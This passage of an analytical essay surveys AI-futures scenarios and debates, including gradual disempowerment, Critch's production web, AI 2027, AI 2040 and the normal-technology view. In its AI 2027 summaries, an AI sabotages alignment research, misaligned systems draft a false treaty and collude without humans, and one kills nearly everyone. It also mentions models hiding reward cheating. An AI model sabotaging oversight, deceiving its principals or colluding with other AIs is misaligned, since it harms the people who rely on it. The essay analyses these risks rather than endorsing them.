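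Optimists can point out that the harm so far has been small, as Christiano himself told BetaKit, and that people found these failures while they could still correct them. Even Zvi, a persistent critic of the AI companies, accepts in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. Amodei argues that the risk depends heavily on how carefully companies train, inspect and restrict their models, and that the right choices can make it very small. He thinks current models provide a lot of evidence about what goes wrong. In an earlier essay, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that even another year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. If AI speeds up that work, a year could bring far more progress than it does now.

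This case is strongest if the faults of weaker models resemble those of more capable ones. Developers could then find a fix on systems that pose little danger and apply it to later systems. Christiano's evidence about penalties gives a reason to doubt this, because a model that cheats less and a model that hides its cheating better can look the same in a test. Zvi also objects that Amodei never explains why he believes superintelligent AI can be built safely, or why Anthropic would realise in time if it couldn't. Amodei runs a company whose strategy depends on whether it can be built safely, though his call for a slowdown goes against some of the company's commercial interests.

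Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would require many years of slower progress. No country's lead would give it that much time, so he concludes that the United States would probably need an agreement with China. Even Amodei's year or two is longer than the usual lead of American models, which he estimates at six to twelve months.

However, slower American progress could also slow China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. If American companies held back each new model for six more months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from. Christiano worries that a company that held back a very powerful model might have it stolen, because security at the leading companies is too weak.

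## Could many powers survive while people lose control?

Slower progress would give developers more time to make AI do what its users want, but people could still lose power afterwards. Many states and companies could survive in rough balance, each with AI that follows its instructions, while the people in them gradually lost influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen without a coup, a sudden jump in AI's abilities or any AI system that seeks power.

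### Why institutions serve people

People influence the economy, culture and the state deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence them without trying, because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence may matter more. It is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

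In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Companies produce what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the rest to people. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody has to know what to calculate. AI could do both. Few companies could refuse to use it, because one that kept people in every decision would lose business to faster and cheaper rivals. People would also have less reason to train for jobs they expected AI to take, which would push employers towards AI even sooner.

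Culture, in Kulveit and colleagues' broad sense, includes beliefs, customs, art and media. An ideology that ruins the people who hold it tends to disappear with them, which limits how harmful it can become. That limit would weaken if AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves. A small precedent began in early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a moody, manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text were then enough to make other companies' models behave similarly.

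A government that replaced its soldiers and officials with AI would depend less on its citizens, even if nobody planned to seize power. The change might look like an improvement, with less crime and corruption and better public services. But if AI systems wrote and interpreted the laws, citizens might be unable to understand or challenge them without AI's help.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have less and less say in what happens. They compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions reach more people than ever but who remain marginal in the states that govern them. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling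 for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the same path from lost jobs to unaffordable basic needs. It classifies the process as unintentional and caused by many agents, so much of the protection would have to come from how society adopts AI and supports people.

### From falling wages to weaker citizens

An example with invented numbers shows how the loss could spread from the economy to the state. Suppose a government taxes wages at 30% and income from capital at 15%. Over twenty years, AI doubles the country's output, while the share that goes to workers falls from 60% to 10%.

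| | At the start | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 180 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 6 |
| Tax from capital | 6 | 27 |
| Workers' share of tax revenue | 75% | 18% |

Workers have lost two-thirds of their income, but the government's revenue has risen from 24 to 33, so its budget shows no sign of a problem. A general strike would now threaten less than a fifth of government revenue, down from at least three-quarters. This is how Drago and Laine's intelligence curse would weaken workers.

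The country could easily afford to compensate the workers. Raising the tax on capital from 15% to about 37% would replace the 40 they have lost. But workers would then depend on a government that no longer needed them much. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people would protect themselves from the economy by relying more on the state.

The owners of capital would also have a reason to fight the tax. Defeating it would save them 40 a year, so they could spend 10 a year on lobbying and persuasion and still gain 30. The tobacco industry spent money for decades to influence policy and public attitudes. AI companies could do the same with better tools for persuasion, and a political victory would leave them with more money for the next campaign.

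None of these steps is inevitable. Voters could pass the tax early, while the government still needed their work, and write it into the constitution. The example shows only that the usual balance between institutions might not help, because companies can weaken people's influence over the state through the same channels that people use to protect it.

### Companies that no longer need people

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells several stories in which competition among many automated companies ends in human extinction. In the first, companies buy software that helps managers and soon replaces them. Companies that automate less fall behind. Automated firms in construction, materials, utilities and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another and eventually form a "production web" that needs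 nothing from anyone else.

At first people benefit from plentiful cheap goods, which also makes it hard to prove in court that the companies are doing harm. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone understands what is happening, the companies are too well defended and too closely tied to people's basic needs for anyone to stop them. They then use up or destroy resources that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

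Critch changes the details to show that they make little difference. Engineers might lose their jobs before managers do. Banks might automate to keep up with the new firms, and governments might demand detailed reports from them. But countries with looser rules then grow faster, and the stricter ones relax theirs or fall behind. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If you distract one person, the others keep going and that person catches up. In the same way, shutting down or aligning one company would not stop the production web if others could take its place.

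He also tells a fast version, in which automated organisations start trading in a new digital currency and dominate the economy in under two years. Three of them begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. To avoid a war, they divide the planet into three sectors, which makes the world multipolar but gives people no part in the arrangement.

Critch's stories illustrate a danger but don't show how likely it is. Critch also assumes that the firms' real objectives, which come from training, differ from what their owners want. In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong, one participant recalls Christiano's objection that AI executives aligned with their shareholders would see the danger and coordinate to avoid it. Automation and trade between firms aren't enough to exclude people if profits still go to human owners who can decide how to spend them.

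Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's later estimate of a 50% chance that humanity gradually gives up control in a way that leads to extinction, most likely between 2030 and 2040. This is a personal judgement, and others who have studied the argument give much lower figures.

### What rivals could destroy between them

Even if people remain in charge, competition could also waste much of what AI makes possible. Rivals might spend their wealth on weapons, neglect safety or fight a destructive war. In June 2026, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* asked readers whether worlds with many powers would lose to competition more than 90% of the value they could otherwise preserve.

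Gordon Tullock's standard economic model of contests helps show what a loss of 90% would require. Suppose equally strong rivals compete for a prize, each one's chance of winning is its share of the total spending, and the spending is otherwise useless. Together, *n* rivals will spend (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize's value. Two rivals waste half of it, five waste 80%, and it takes more than ten to waste over 90%.

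The model assumes everything can be captured. If two rivals could securely defend four-fifths of the total and competed only for the rest, they would waste 10% of the total. The loss therefore depends heavily on whether attack or defence is easier. An agreement to share the prize would avoid all the waste. Ozzie Gooen, replying to the poll, thought that reasonably sensible powers could have smart AI negotiate for them, and that the bigger question was who would control them.

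In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that even if alignment is solved, people who care about beauty or preventing suffering may lose ground to those with "locust-like" values, who want only to grow and consume resources. Suppose one power grows at 10% a year and another grows at 9% because it spends more on things it values for their own sake. After a century the first will have grown about 2.5 times as much as the second, and after five centuries nearly 100 times as much.

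This difference would take a long time to matter at today's growth rates, but it would matter much sooner if AI let economies double every year. It would stop widening once both powers ran out of room to grow. One reader of Carlsmith's talk guessed that doing nothing about locust-like values would lose about 20% of the future's value, and thought serious precautions would be necessary if war in space did not strongly favour defence.

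### Would ownership protect people?

Tom Davidson replies in detail to Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he describes as rough notes. He agrees that people may stop earning wages, but argues that if AI systems own nothing, the income from their work will go to people who own capital, who can have AI invest it for them. As the main customers, they would also influence what culture AI produced.

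Davidson concedes that only a small fraction of people may own much capital. He therefore expects extreme concentration of power among humans, and thinks the loss of power by all humans is about a tenth as likely if alignment is solved. That difference matters to the few who keep their power, but if a few thousand owners made every decision, everyone else would already have lost the division of power between rulers and citizens.

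Davidson suggests that government could spread ownership more widely by taxing AI, giving everyone some of the money, and requiring them to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then have an income that the government didn't have to approve every year, but they would still depend on it to enforce their property rights. If they lived entirely on their investments and lost them, they would have no wages to live on or rebuild their savings with.

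Owners can also lose influence without anyone confiscating their property. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landowners who were powerful when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Davidson replies that good AI advisers would help owners invest in whatever was growing. Whether this would protect owners depends on how faithfully the advisers serve them. If AI managers diverted 1% of people's assets every year to purposes the owners didn't share, and all assets grew equally fast, people would still control about 61% after fifty years. At 5% a year, they would control only about 8%. Ownership would protect people well against small, occasional faults but not against moderate ones that nobody corrected.

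Votes raise a similar problem. In his reply to Davidson, Kulveit points out that British officials still do many things in the monarch's name, although the monarch has little say in them. Another reader objects that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I and later overthrew James II, which looks more like a violent takeover than gradual disempowerment. The example shows that an office can outlast its power, but it is poor evidence that people give up power without noticing.

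### Would good advice be enough?

If leaders had honest and very capable AI advisers, they could ask whether their decisions would make them lose control. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, expects them to ask and to act on the answer. In the LessWrong discussion, he argues that shareholders, board members and officials all want to keep their power, so they would reject any arrangement that an adviser said would take it away, even if they cared about nobody else.

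Kulveit disagrees about how much power such people have now. He thinks prime ministers and chief executives often serve the institutions they nominally run. Institutions will develop and deploy most AI, so that AI may serve their interests. He imagines a citizen whose AI adviser admits that people are losing control but refuses to help change the government, because its overseers in government would consider the request illegal.

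Greenblatt's argument seems right about a leader who can keep power by acting alone. It is weaker when one leader's safety depends on what others do. Another participant gives the example of a treaty to stop a race to remove human oversight of AI. If half the decision-makers let their AI negotiate and the other half refuse, the race continues. One of the paper's authors accepts that aligned AI would look for a way out of the race, and thinks the main question is how hard it would be to coordinate.

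Davidson expects coordination to be fairly easy because few countries and companies would have to agree, and they would deal with one another repeatedly. Suppose two governments each get 3 units of benefit a year if both limit their use of AI and 1 if neither does. If only one cheats, it gets 5 that year and the other gets 0, and neither limits its use again. Keeping the agreement is better for both if next year's results matter to them more than half as much as this year's. But if cheating for one year could give a government a permanent lead, the other might be unable to punish it later. Slow AI progress makes such a lead less likely, so it should make cooperation easier.

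An agreement is harder to maintain when more powers are involved. If each power has a 95% chance of keeping it in a given year, and their choices are independent, there is a 90% chance that two powers will both keep it but only a 36% chance that twenty all will. The governments also have to check one another's AI. Davidson describes a possible deadlock in which one country's AI can't verify another's without inspecting its training data and code, and neither country will let a rival's unverified AI see its own.

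### Would people let it happen?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes delegating decisions from permanently losing control. A society that lets AI run its hospitals can still be able to replace the system or change its instructions. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to reverse it.

Davidson thinks a slow process would give people time to study the problem as it developed, with better AI to help them, and to reverse it. He also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long. Over several years, millions of AI researchers working over 100 times as fast as people could probably fix the remaining faults, unless the AI was misaligned enough to sabotage the work.

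But someone has to assign them to the task. In the most persuasive scenario Davidson could construct for this danger, about 20 leading companies and several groups of countries compete. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop offering models that give unwelcome warnings. People adopt ideologies that justify what competition encourages them to do, including the belief that AI deserves to inherit the future. Davidson found this more convincing than he expected but still unlikely, partly because AI has to be truthful where people can check its claims, and that honesty might carry over to subjects where they can't.

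The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that such scenarios leave out organised resistance. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens disempowerment but omit feedback that could stop it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. Today's opponents of AI include highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička imagines open conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and those who have lost jobs or freedom because of it.

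Jedlička also expects countries to follow different paths. The European Union might use its welfare states and labour laws to soften job losses, while China's government might control how companies deploy AI. A smooth change could continue for years and then end in an unexpected revolt. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sharp break caused by people expecting an AI breakthrough, possibly before it arrives. Such a break could slow AI, stop it or change who controls it.

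Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth or the same everywhere. His historical examples are less reassuring about how it would end, because the machine-breakers did not stop mechanisation. He acknowledges that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. A government facing unrest might also automate its police sooner, so resistance could speed up disempowerment.

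The timing of the economic losses could make resistance harder still. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse only shortly before it is complete. Workers would have the most power to demand lasting protection while their wages were rising and few of them felt threatened. By the time most of them wanted to strike, employers and governments might hardly need them. If automation took sixty years instead of six, people would have longer to act, but their wages could still be rising for most of that time.

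## What does each major scenario assume?

Scenario writers combine assumptions about speed, ceilings, concentration of power and alignment into a single story. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fast takeoff with two endings. *AI 2040* (AI Futures Project, July 2026), by Kokotajlo's team, describes how governments could avoid both. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", expect it to change society gradually, as electricity did.

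Two *Foreign Affairs* articles focus on the United States and China. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026, available through Kritik Bakış) sets out eight possible worlds for American leaders to plan for. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026, available through QOSHE), the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl predicts that each country could lead in different parts of AI. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay on LessWrong, gives probabilities that one country, several countries or no humans will end up in control.

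| Scenario | Speed | Ceiling | Concentration of power | Alignment | Who holds power at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | AI makes research 50 times faster by September 2027 | Too high to protect rivals | One company leads by months | Hard, and quick fixes fail | Misaligned AI |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Similar, after a delay of a few months | Too high to protect rivals | The American government merges the leading projects | Solved in America but not in China | A small American committee, which may or may not give up its power |
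| *AI 2040* | Fast by default, but a treaty delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 | A legal limit that governments raise together | America and China stay level by agreement | Hard, but perhaps solvable in a decade | Mainly America and China, while aligned AI controls nuclear weapons |
| Normal technology | Gradual, over decades | Real-world testing and slow adoption limit what AI can do | AI spreads gradually through the economy | Unsolved, but other controls help | People, who decide how to use AI |
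| Eight worlds | Either superintelligence or slower, uneven progress | Present in half the worlds | Depends on how easy copying is and whether China races | A danger, but not one of the three questions | One country, two or many |
| Kahl's forecast | No intelligence explosion | A lead in one area doesn't carry over to others | America leads in models and chips, China perhaps in cheap AI and robots | A risk that both countries share | America and China, unevenly |
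| *Outcomes* essay | Even odds of superintelligence by the end of 2031 | Too high to protect rivals | The leader probably tries for sole control | Hard, especially in a race | No humans (58%), several countries (25%) or one (17%) |

### From automated research to a committee vote

In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. It concentrates on building AI that can do AI research. In early 2026, AI helps it improve its training methods 50% faster than people could alone. By March 2027, AI writes all the code and progress is four times as fast. By September, 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 each think roughly 50 times as fast as a person. They speed up research about 50-fold, and a shortage of compute for experiments keeps them from speeding it up more.

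So far, the real acceleration looks roughly similar to the one in "AI 2027". In that scenario, OpenBrain's newest AI can triple the pace of research on training methods by January 2027. "AI 2027" attributes about half of AI progress to such research, so AI as a whole would improve about twice as fast. METR estimated a similar speedup at Anthropic, 1.9-fold, but attributed only part of it to AI.

China's leading developer, DeepCent, steals one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027 but is still two months behind in August. China has 10% of the world's AI compute, while OpenBrain has 20% and all American companies together have 70%. By August, OpenBrain's AI makes research 25 times as fast, and DeepCent's makes it 10 times as fast. Two months of research at 25 times the usual speed achieves what would otherwise take about four years, and at 50 times, over eight years. OpenBrain therefore fears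 that even a short pause would give China the lead.

Then OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work to make its successor loyal to itself. Someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company leaders and government officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and each ending follows from a 6–4 result.

In the **race ending**, the committee votes to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials in Washington. American and Chinese AI systems each persuade their own country's military to build new weapons as fast as possible. In 2029 the two governments agree to replace their AI with a shared system that is supposed to serve both countries but is really a compromise between the two misaligned AIs. In 2030 the shared system kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

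In the **slowdown ending**, the committee votes to reassess. Researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them contradicting one another, and shut the model down. Its replacement reasons in readable English but speeds up research only 20-fold instead of 70-fold, and DeepCent catches up. The American president responds by merging the five trailing American AI companies into OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%, five times China's share. OpenBrain then solves alignment and slowly regains the lead. By 2030, an AI-assisted coup has replaced China's government, and countries are joining a world government under American control.

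The committee that commands the AI has 10 to 20 members, about half of them technology executives and half government officials, including the president. It keeps the 2028 election mostly fair, partly because its members support different candidates. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this arrangement couldn't last, because people would eventually realise how much power the committee had. The committee would then have to either surrender that power or use AI to end democracy, and they consider both outcomes plausible.

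### Where several powers could have survived

China's government falls in the slowdown ending because its AI betrays it. In February 2028, American AI speeds up research 200-fold and Chinese AI 150-fold, so the two are still fairly close. In July, China's AI secretly offers to abandon China in return for a share of the resources in space. The American and Chinese AI systems then write a false treaty for the public, which appears to give both governments almost everything they want.

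If China's AI had been loyal to its government, the two countries could have signed a treaty like that and kept it. Two powers would have survived a takeoff as fast as any in the published scenarios. But China would still have been the weaker partner, so the balance might not have lasted if America's advantage in compute had kept widening the gap.

A slower takeoff could have interrupted this sequence of events earlier. If automated research had been only four times as fast as human research, DeepCent's two-month lag would have equaled eight months of ordinary progress instead of four to eight years. OpenBrain could have stopped using Agent-4 with much less risk of losing to China, and the Chinese government would have had less reason to trust AI it hadn't properly tested.

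A low ceiling on progress could have had a similar effect. Kokotajlo and colleagues give an example in which ordinary researchers would reach the ceiling after five to ten years. AI working 100 times as fast would reach it in 18 to 37 days, and a rival two months behind could then catch up. In the scenario this never happens, because Agent-4 invents a new kind of AI soon after approaching the limits of its own design.

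The race ending also shows why it matters who holds power in a multipolar world. Neither country's AI defeats the other. The two AIs negotiate a division of control without human involvement, and that division lasts until they build a common successor.

### How likely is one detailed story?

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, describes a trade-off between detail and likelihood in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Vague predictions are more likely to come true, but a detailed story gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if that story is unlikely. If getting from automated research to a single winner takes four steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole sequence has a 24% chance. Each detail added to the story lowers that chance further.

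The ending can still be much more likely than the particular events that lead to it. For example, the same committee could end up in charge even if China failed to steal OpenBrain's model. A detailed scenario can show that each event could plausibly lead to the next and that no two events conflict, but not how likely that path is or how many other paths lead to the same outcome or a better one.

A coherent scenario is still useful. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments treat AI forecasts much as defence planners treat a possible war over Taiwan. Planners prepare for that war because it is plausible and would be very serious, without waiting for everyone to agree on its probability. A scenario also makes it easier to ask what a government could do at each point to change the outcome.

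The two endings of *AI 2027* are an imperfect test of this kind because they differ in more than the vote. In the slowdown ending, researchers also solve alignment within a few months. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the race ending the only realistic one and objects that the other contains "wildly optimistic miracles". Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending to depict a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. They warn that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation.

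The early successes of *AI 2027* are only limited evidence for the rest of its scenario. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander credits it with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026. But *AI 2027* based its predictions up to 2026 largely on existing trends in compute, training methods and benchmark scores. From 2027 on, the scenario depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, which *AI 2027* describes as much harder to predict. It says the takeoff could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than the one it describes.

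They have also moved their forecasts later. When they published the scenario, Kokotajlo's median estimate for AI that can do virtually everything people can was 2028, and Lifland's and Thomas Larsen's were 2031. By November 2025 their medians were 2030, 2035 and 2033, according to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The delay doesn't directly affect the scenario's account of who wins, since AI that arrives in 2033 could still take off within a year. But it could help other powers if it gave China time to make more advanced chips or governments time to negotiate.

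### Keeping power divided by treaty

*AI 2040* shares most of the assumptions of *AI 2027*, including that takeoff will be fast unless somebody stops it and that alignment is hard. In *AI 2040*, however, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down together. The AI Futures Project calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Alexander, who helped write it but is not a listed author, explains that its American leaders make only good decisions. The other governments in the scenario pursue their own interests and cheat when it benefits them.

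The authors think China could accept the deal because it also fears losing control of AI, and because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be better for it than second place.

The deal depends on advanced chips. Only a few companies can design or make them, so the two governments first take joint control of the supply. They then use sales records and the enormous electricity demand of large data centres to find existing chips, and move these to data centres that each side can inspect. AI companies keep competing, but only below a limit on AI's capabilities that both governments raise at the same time. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen as saying that this would spread the change over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of a single year.

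The Plan A team estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. Astral Codex Ten reports the team's calculation that a secret project with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If software efficiency kept tripling every year, the hidden chips could do as much work four years from now as all the world's chips can do today. But the secret project would have to make those improvements itself or steal them, and the inspected data centres would be improving too. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that the team remains substantially uncertain.

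In the mid-2030s, both countries pause development once AI is about as capable as the best human experts. They keep this AI in secure data centres, have people and other AI systems monitor it, and use it for years of alignment research. They can't wait indefinitely, because arms treaties often collapse, secret projects keep advancing, and better technology may eventually let anyone with a few hidden supercomputers train dangerous AI.

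Slowing AI research would not be enough to keep America and China level. If America's economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would grow about ninefold in ten years. Plan A therefore limits the fastest AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties can monitor. This directly addresses Davidson's argument that one country could outgrow the others, but it requires governments to monitor factories as well as data centres.

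Around 2040, governments become confident that AI is aligned and let it control nuclear weapons and other means of ultimate force. Human leaders still make everyday policy, but the AI can refuse to help with a coup or to launch a nuclear war. Power would stay divided between America and China only as long as this AI upheld the arrangement. By Bostrom's definition, a world with such an authority could be close to a singleton.

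Other countries would get access to AI and a share of the wealth, but Alexander describes them as observers who don't really vote. The plan's effect on ordinary citizens is also uncertain. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, reports that only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. Everyone would receive a dividend, rising from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Citizens would be rich, but their governments would hardly need their work, which is what Drago and Laine fear. The plan relies on voters and politicians using good AI advice to protect themselves while they still can.

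One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that private companies would keep their role. The reader argues that a government would probably take them over if it believed superintelligence was close and dangerous, especially if the companies were unpopular with voters. Power could then stay divided between states even if companies within each state no longer competed.

### What if AI stays a normal technology?

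Narayanan and Kapoor reject the assumption, shared by *AI 2027* and Plan A, that automated research will lead to superintelligence, because they think AI will have to learn from use in the real world, which takes time. In their view, whether a system can do everything people can depends on its surroundings as well as its design, so nobody will create such a system simply by training a larger model in a laboratory.

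Narayanan and Kapoor still think AI could eventually do most intellectual tasks, just as machines now do far more physical work than people. But companies would adopt it gradually, as they found uses for it and learned to trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. People would also have plenty of work controlling AI and deciding how to use it.

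If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the first step in *AI 2027* fails. OpenBrain couldn't gain years of progress in two months inside its own data centres, and its rivals could watch it deploy each improvement. But in Sytsma's model, a country that learns from wider use of AI can build up a large lead even without an intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor's view therefore counts more strongly against a sudden winner than against a gradual one.

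In 2025 the researcher Nicholas Carlini brought Narayanan and Kapoor together with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen to write a joint statement, which Asterisk published. They agreed on 11 points, including that AI will remain a normal technology until it can do virtually everything people can, and that a system that could do so within the next decade would not be normal. They also agreed that AI may soon match experts on most existing benchmarks while still failing at ordinary tasks, such as reliably booking a flight.

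All five consider alignment unsolved and think people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They oppose letting current AI control critical systems, including nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decisions. They want independent audits, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government. They also agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, though Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that one will happen.

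One of their shared predictions was that AI in early 2029 would still be unable to discover new science independently, but AI had already solved dozens of prominent open problems in mathematics by October 2026. This is some evidence for Kokotajlo's side, though it doesn't settle the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise the bottleneck of waiting for feedback from the physical world, and mathematicians can check a proof without such feedback.

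Three disagreements remain important for the division of power:

- **Automated research.** Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect it to accelerate progress dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data and other outside limits to hold it back.
- **Benchmarks.** Both teams see a gap between test scores and practical usefulness, but they disagree about its size. Kokotajlo's side treats some tests of research skill as important evidence that AI will soon automate research.
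- **Control.** Narayanan and Kapoor think people can manage AI with other safeguards even if alignment is imperfect. Kokotajlo's side agrees about weaker systems but expects those safeguards to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they discuss why it is hard to find middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*.

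### Copying, racing and uneven leads

The *Foreign Affairs* framework describes eight possible worlds without choosing between these views. The worlds combine two possible answers to each of three questions: whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether breakthroughs are easy to copy, and whether China is racing to build the most advanced AI.

If superintelligence is possible but hard to copy, and China is racing to build it, the result is something like an arms race in which even a narrow lead could be decisive. If China isn't racing, the United States gets there alone. If superintelligence is easy to copy and China is racing, it spreads to many countries and perhaps to criminals or terrorists. If it is easy to copy and China isn't racing, the United States dominates only briefly before others catch up. So even superintelligence doesn't guarantee a single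 winner, and how long any winner stays ahead depends on how easy the technology is to copy.

The stakes are lower in the worlds without superintelligence. If copying is hard and China races, the two countries compete for years through research, robotics and manufacturing. Kritik Bakış's version of the article also notes that American policy can change these conditions. For example, controls on chip exports can make copying harder, and China will decide whether to race based partly on how quickly it thinks AI is improving.

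*AI 2027* moves between these worlds. China copies OpenBrain's model by stealing it, but better security and a shortage of chips then make catching up hard. The story's other turning point is about alignment, which none of the framework's three questions covers. The framework treats loss of control as a danger that governments must manage, whereas in *AI 2027* it determines who wins. The framework's question about superintelligence also combines how far AI improves with how fast. Rivals would have far more time to copy each step if AI took twenty years to reach superintelligence than if it took one.

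*Advanced AI possible futures*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, separately varies whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or several compete. This allows for fast progress with several competing developers, which the common view of takeoff tends to exclude.

Kahl and *AI 2027* use almost the same figures for compute but reach very different conclusions. Kahl estimates that American companies control about 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10%. *AI 2027* gives the same percentages for August 2027, and in its scenario this advantage helps America take control of the world. Kahl expects what he calls asymmetric bipolarity, in which America leads in the most advanced models and services while China spreads cheaper AI around the world and builds it into factories, vehicles and robots.

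These forecasts differ because Kahl thinks a lead in one area doesn't automatically produce a lead in another. He argues that the best Chinese models are already almost as useful as the best American ones for drafting text, translation or routine programming. He also expects China to benefit from the Trump administration's decision in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, then the company's second most powerful AI chip. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, superintelligent AI designs better robots and directs workers in converting car factories to make them, so a lead in software becomes a lead in manufacturing within months. Kahl's forecast is persuasive if turning a software lead into a manufacturing lead takes many years, but much less so if AI can do it quickly.

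*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* shows how strongly a forecast can depend on alignment even if nothing else changes. It gives a two-thirds chance that the leading project tries to gain control for one country and a one-third chance that it aims for shared power. It gives an attempt at sole control a one-in-four chance of avoiding catastrophe, because a race leaves little time for safety, and an attempt to share power a three-in-four chance. Together, these estimates imply about a 17% chance that one country ends up in control, a 25% chance that several countries share power, and a 58% chance of catastrophe. If humanity avoids catastrophe, power has a 60% chance of staying divided between countries.

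These are one person's judgements. If an attempt at sole control were as safe as an attempt to share power, the chance of a single dominant country would rise from 17% to 50%, while the chance of several powers would stay at 25%, even though takeoff would be just as fast as before.

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* also describes four ways that power could stay divided. Countries might build superintelligence together under mutual inspection, or discover a secret project and force it to share. They might threaten sabotage to stop one another from pulling ahead until they could agree on a treaty. Or a country that had gained overwhelming power might choose to give it up. None of these requires a slow takeoff, but the first three require governments to notice what their rivals are doing in time to respond.

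## Which premises divide scenario writers from forecasters?

Scenario writers work out a detailed causal story of the future, while forecasters give probabilities for precisely defined questions. The two groups often reach very different conclusions about AI, even after long discussion. The most direct evidence on why they disagree comes from a study in which researchers worried about AI and sceptical forecasters searched together for facts that might change their minds.

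### A search for decisive questions

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports on 22 people who worked together for the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2023. Each estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

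Half of the participants, safety researchers and others who knew the subject well, were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them. The sceptical half consisted of nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The concerned group gave more weight to causal arguments with several steps, as scenario writers do, although Rosenberg and colleagues didn't choose them for writing scenarios.

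Over eight weeks, the concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. This small convergence was partly due to outside events. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the response of governments and the public to GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released.

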